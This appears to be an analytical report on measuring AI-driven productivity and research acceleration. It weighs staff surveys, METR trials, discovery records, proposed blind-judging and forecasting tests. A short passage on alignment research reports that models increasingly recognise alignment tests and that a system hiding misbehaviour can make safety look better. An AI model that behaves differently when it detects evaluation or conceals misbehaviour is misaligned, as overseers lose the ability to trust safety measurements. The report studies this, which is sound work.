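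Redwood Research gives more weight to what workers report. It considers surveys of employees, managers and leaders at AI companies one of the best current ways to assess how much AI speeds up their work, especially with models that the public can't use. Outsiders can't run trials on those models, and trials are slow. METR reported on its second trial about six months after starting it, and the next month Anthropic was polling its staff about a stronger model than any the developers in the trial had used.

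Developers who refuse paid work give up income, which people answering a poll do not, and an illustrative calculation (not METR's) shows what a refusal could mean. The second trial paid developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, on condition that they did about half their tasks without AI. If two tasks each take one hour with AI and three without it, a developer in the trial earns $200 but spends two more hours than if they had used AI for both. Someone who values an hour at $100 would be indifferent, and would refuse if AI made them more than three times as fast. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, the same person would accept however large the speed-up. Refusals therefore give some evidence of the size of the gain, but they also depend heavily on pay, and the calculation ignores how much people dislike working without AI.

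A developer's refusal to work without AI shows that they expect it to speed them up. The participants in the 2025 trial also expected a speed-up, and most of them kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down. A worker's reported speed-up and their refusal to work without AI come from the same belief, so neither can confirm the other.

Those who would count only results point out that much of a gain can be lost before a product is finished. In GitHub's records, supervised agents raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that speeding up the inputs to AI research does not guarantee faster outputs. It adds that the most informative data, such as laboratories'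 internal productivity figures, is proprietary.

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried to apply this standard to public data in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). They collected records of discoveries and looked for a change of slope around January 2026:

- Security flaws: sharp acceleration. Published flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Those in OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from 6 to 39 by early August.
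- Mathematics: likely some acceleration, which is hard to measure. New combinatorics preprints on arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but the number of preprints is not a count of discoveries.
- Optimisation: no clear acceleration in seven records, which include the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best proven bound on the cost of multiplying large matrices.

These results are hard to interpret. People may find more security flaws because they now spend far more money looking for them. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws grew 45%, while the number known to have been used by attackers grew 10%, though exploitation can follow months later. For papers, Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no sign that each one contains more results, measured by figures, tables, theorems and lemmas. AI companies may also be keeping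 their best optimisations secret.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows what the slope would have been without AI. Discoveries often get harder as a field matures. The yearly speed gains of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025. If a field's pace would have halved without AI but instead stayed level, AI has doubled the pace, even though the graph shows a straight line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also raises the possibility that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

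### Matching the claim to the measure

Much of the dispute goes away once the claim is specific, because each kind of evidence suits a different claim. The matching below is a judgement based on the studies' methods and known flaws, and no study has tested it.

| Claim about | Measure that tests it | Likely direction of error | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a task | Randomized trial on tasks fixed before the draw | Too small a gain if people hold back the tasks AI suits best; too large if the tasks are tidy exercises | Remembered time savings; an agent's score when working alone |
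| A person's output | Randomized access to AI for weeks at a time, with all the work judged for value | Too large a gain if people are out of practice without AI | Lines of code; the share of code AI writes; estimates from session logs |
| An organisation's shipped work | Finished products that people use, compared between adopters and similar non-adopters | Too small if firms are still adapting; too large if adopters were about to speed up anyway | Pull requests; average gains per programmer |
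| Research pace | Growth in a fixed measure of results, after allowing for computing power and staff | Too large if a new method or more chips get counted as AI's work; too small if progress would have slowed or stays secret | Staff polls; numbers of papers; lists of announced discoveries |

Evidence from one row supports a claim in the next only with a further assumption, and some of those assumptions can be measured. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends reading them together because their weaknesses differ. One metric uses software to record how researchers divide their time. When AI saves researchers time on coding, this would show whether they spend it thinking, writing more code or checking the AI's work, which determines how a gain on one task affects a person's output. Companies could collect this data now, but they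 would have to protect employees' privacy.

### "Our staff produce four times as much"

This claim can't be evaluated without a baseline and a definition of output. The most useful reading is that a typical researcher's work over a month is worth four times what it would be without AI, with the researcher free to choose different tasks in each case. This is value uplift, which belongs in the second row of the table.

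A company could test how much AI raises the value of its researchers' work by randomly choosing which weeks each volunteer works without AI, then asking colleagues who don't know which weeks those were to rate what each person achieved. The trial could be small. Suppose, as a guess, that the value of one researcher's work typically varies by a factor of about 2.2 from week to week for reasons unrelated to AI (a standard deviation of 0.8 in logarithms). If 20 people each work two weeks with AI and two weeks without, the trial has 40 person-weeks of each kind. The 95% interval then runs from the estimate divided by 1.4 to the estimate multiplied by 1.4. An estimate of 4x would rule out gains below about 2.8x, and an estimate of 2x would rule out gains above about 2.8x.

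Claims of large speed-ups can be checked with less data than claims of small ones. METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks, and its results were consistent with either a modest speed-up or none, but the effect being tested for was between a few per cent and perhaps 20%.

The errors in such a test would mostly exaggerate the speedup from AI. People out of practice would be slow at first without AI, and they might save suitable work for the weeks when they have it. A result well below 4x would be strong evidence against the claim, while a result of 4x would need a longer trial to see whether the gap shrinks as people regain practice. Staff would have to accept two weeks without AI, and a company might well refuse to lose their output, though the loss would be large only if the claim were roughly true.

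The present evidence does not establish either outcome. Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of about 4x, but this is self-reported. If AI sped up only coding, reconciling the eightfold rise in merged code with 4x under Kwa's formula requires that researchers used to spend two thirds of their time coding, since 8^(2/3) = 4. If they spent half their time coding, AI would also have to double the speed of their other work. METR's survey respondents, who were asked about value directly, gave medians of 2x or less.

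The staff's belief is documented, and a substantial gain is likely. A fourfold gain in value is unconfirmed and probably too high. A gain somewhere between 1.5x and 3x fits the evidence better, but nobody has measured it.

### "AI has doubled the pace of our research"

The claim that AI has doubled the pace of research has two parts, that the pace has doubled and that AI is the cause. Checking the pace requires a measure that stays the same over time. Chan and colleagues suggest compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score. This kind of progress compounds, so if the computing power needed used to fall threefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean a ninefold fall, which used to take two years.

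Attributing faster progress to AI requires subtracting the effects of everything else that changed. By Greenblatt's rule, a laboratory that triples its computing power for experiments and doubles its staff makes algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast (3^0.45 × 2^0.55) with no help from AI. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the figure is lower. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Such a jump would appear in any company's trend whether or not its researchers used AI.

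METR (2026), in a July note on measuring AI's ability to optimise code, points out that capability trends lag research because an improvement appears in them only once a company has built it into a model. Results also need checking twice. In the NanoGPT tests described in the same note, agents running GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR measured the final programs again.

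Three findings together would come close to confirming the claim:

1. An outside reviewer sees the compute-efficiency record and finds a doubled rate over several generations of models.
2. The rise is clearly larger than growth in staff and computing power can explain.
3. A list of the advances behind it, written as they happened, shows what AI contributed to each.

If later models fell back to the old trend, that would count heavily against the claim that AI is compressing research. So would a list showing that people made the main advances without much help from AI. Anthropic's researchers said in the spring that this was true of the main advances that preceded Mythos Preview.

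For Anthropic, METR's October assessment is the closest thing to a test in the correct row of the table. Its figures imply a factor of roughly 1.8 from AI, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. The public optimisation records show no change in slope, but they don't include work that companies keep private.

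The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI has noticeably sped up research at one company, possibly by almost a factor of two, but not that it has doubled the speed. It supports only weaker claims about companies that no outsider has reviewed.

### Tests for alignment research

Both tests assume some agreed way to recognise more or better results, and alignment research has none. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research for this reason, since a system that hides its misbehaviour can make safety look better than it is. Benchmark scores don't solve the problem, because a model that behaves better on alignment tests may just have recognised them. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able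 to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how much AI helps safety teams with how much it helps other teams. Staff surveys are one of the easiest ways to start, and trials take more effort. The comparison could be useful even if everyone overestimates their own gain, as long as the teams overestimate by similar amounts.

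The four tests below could go further. Apart from METR's forecasting pilot, they are proposals based on the studies of software and research work, and no one seems to have published a case of using them to measure the speed of alignment research.

Suppose a team lists several dozen alignment problems in advance, defines what would count as solving each, and forecasts how long each would take without AI. Forecasts are often too short, so the team needs to correct for its usual error. If its projects before AI took 1.5 times as long as forecast and the new ones take 0.75 times as long, the speed factor is 1.5/0.75, or 2. Comparing the new projects directly with their forecasts would give only 1.33. People may have forgotten how slow the work was before AI, so it would be better to also do a random subset of the problems without AI. Unfinished problems have to stay in the count, or the team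 will seem faster whenever it gives up on a hard one.

Measuring research speed by counting solved problems requires a long list. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, of which METR counted 13 with dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. If solutions come at random at a rate of two a year, about one year in seven will have four or more by luck alone, so a doubling would take years to recognise. A change would show up sooner with smaller problems, but AI is also likely to help most with those.

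In **blind judging**, experts rate reports from work done with and without AI. Unlike the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study, they don't know which is which. Organisers would need to put all reports into the same plain format, so that polished prose can't sway the judges, and use several judges for each report.

Judges can also miss the hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Planting errors in the reports is one way to estimate how many they miss. If judges catch 12 of 20 planted errors and find 30 real ones, the reports probably contain about 50 real errors, of which 20 remain. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so 20 is more likely too low than too high. Chan and colleagues propose a related check, in which companies later re-examine AI-generated research and record what share had defects.

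The trial that would test the fourfold claim could work here if it randomly assigned AI access to whole teams for short periods. If it assigned access to individuals, a researcher without AI could ask a colleague who has it. Each team would write down its plans before the assignment, so that it could not save work suited to AI for the weeks with access. An alignment project rarely finishes in two weeks, so judges would have to rate how much a team had learned, which is less reliable than timing a task. Comparing a new model with an old one, as in METR's fine-tuning pilot, would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but an AI company needs that figure to estimate how much a new model will speed up its research.

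Dated forecasts can test claims about pace. Before the work begins, the people making the claim can write down when they would expect to finish at the old pace and at the new one. If a team used to need a year for a certain kind of project and says that AI has doubled its pace, it should finish the next one in about six months. Taking eleven months would count against the claim, and ten projects forecast this way would make a fair test.

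Forecasts can also show which future evidence would change people's minds. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute, in a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast, defined as a two-year period before 2029 with as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute includes gains from both larger training runs and better algorithms. For example, it increases fourfold if a model is trained with twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance.

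| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups. The forecasts support this, but nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, and both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI succeeded. Success on such projects would bring the groups' forecasts closer without showing that research had sped up. The participants gave little weight to good scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

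METR calls the results only suggestive. The 18 participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently. The pilot also covered AI progress in general rather than alignment. An equivalent question for alignment might be whether, by a certain date, blind judges will rate a month-long alignment project by agents at least as highly as one by experienced researchers. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that agents were well short of that in July 2026.
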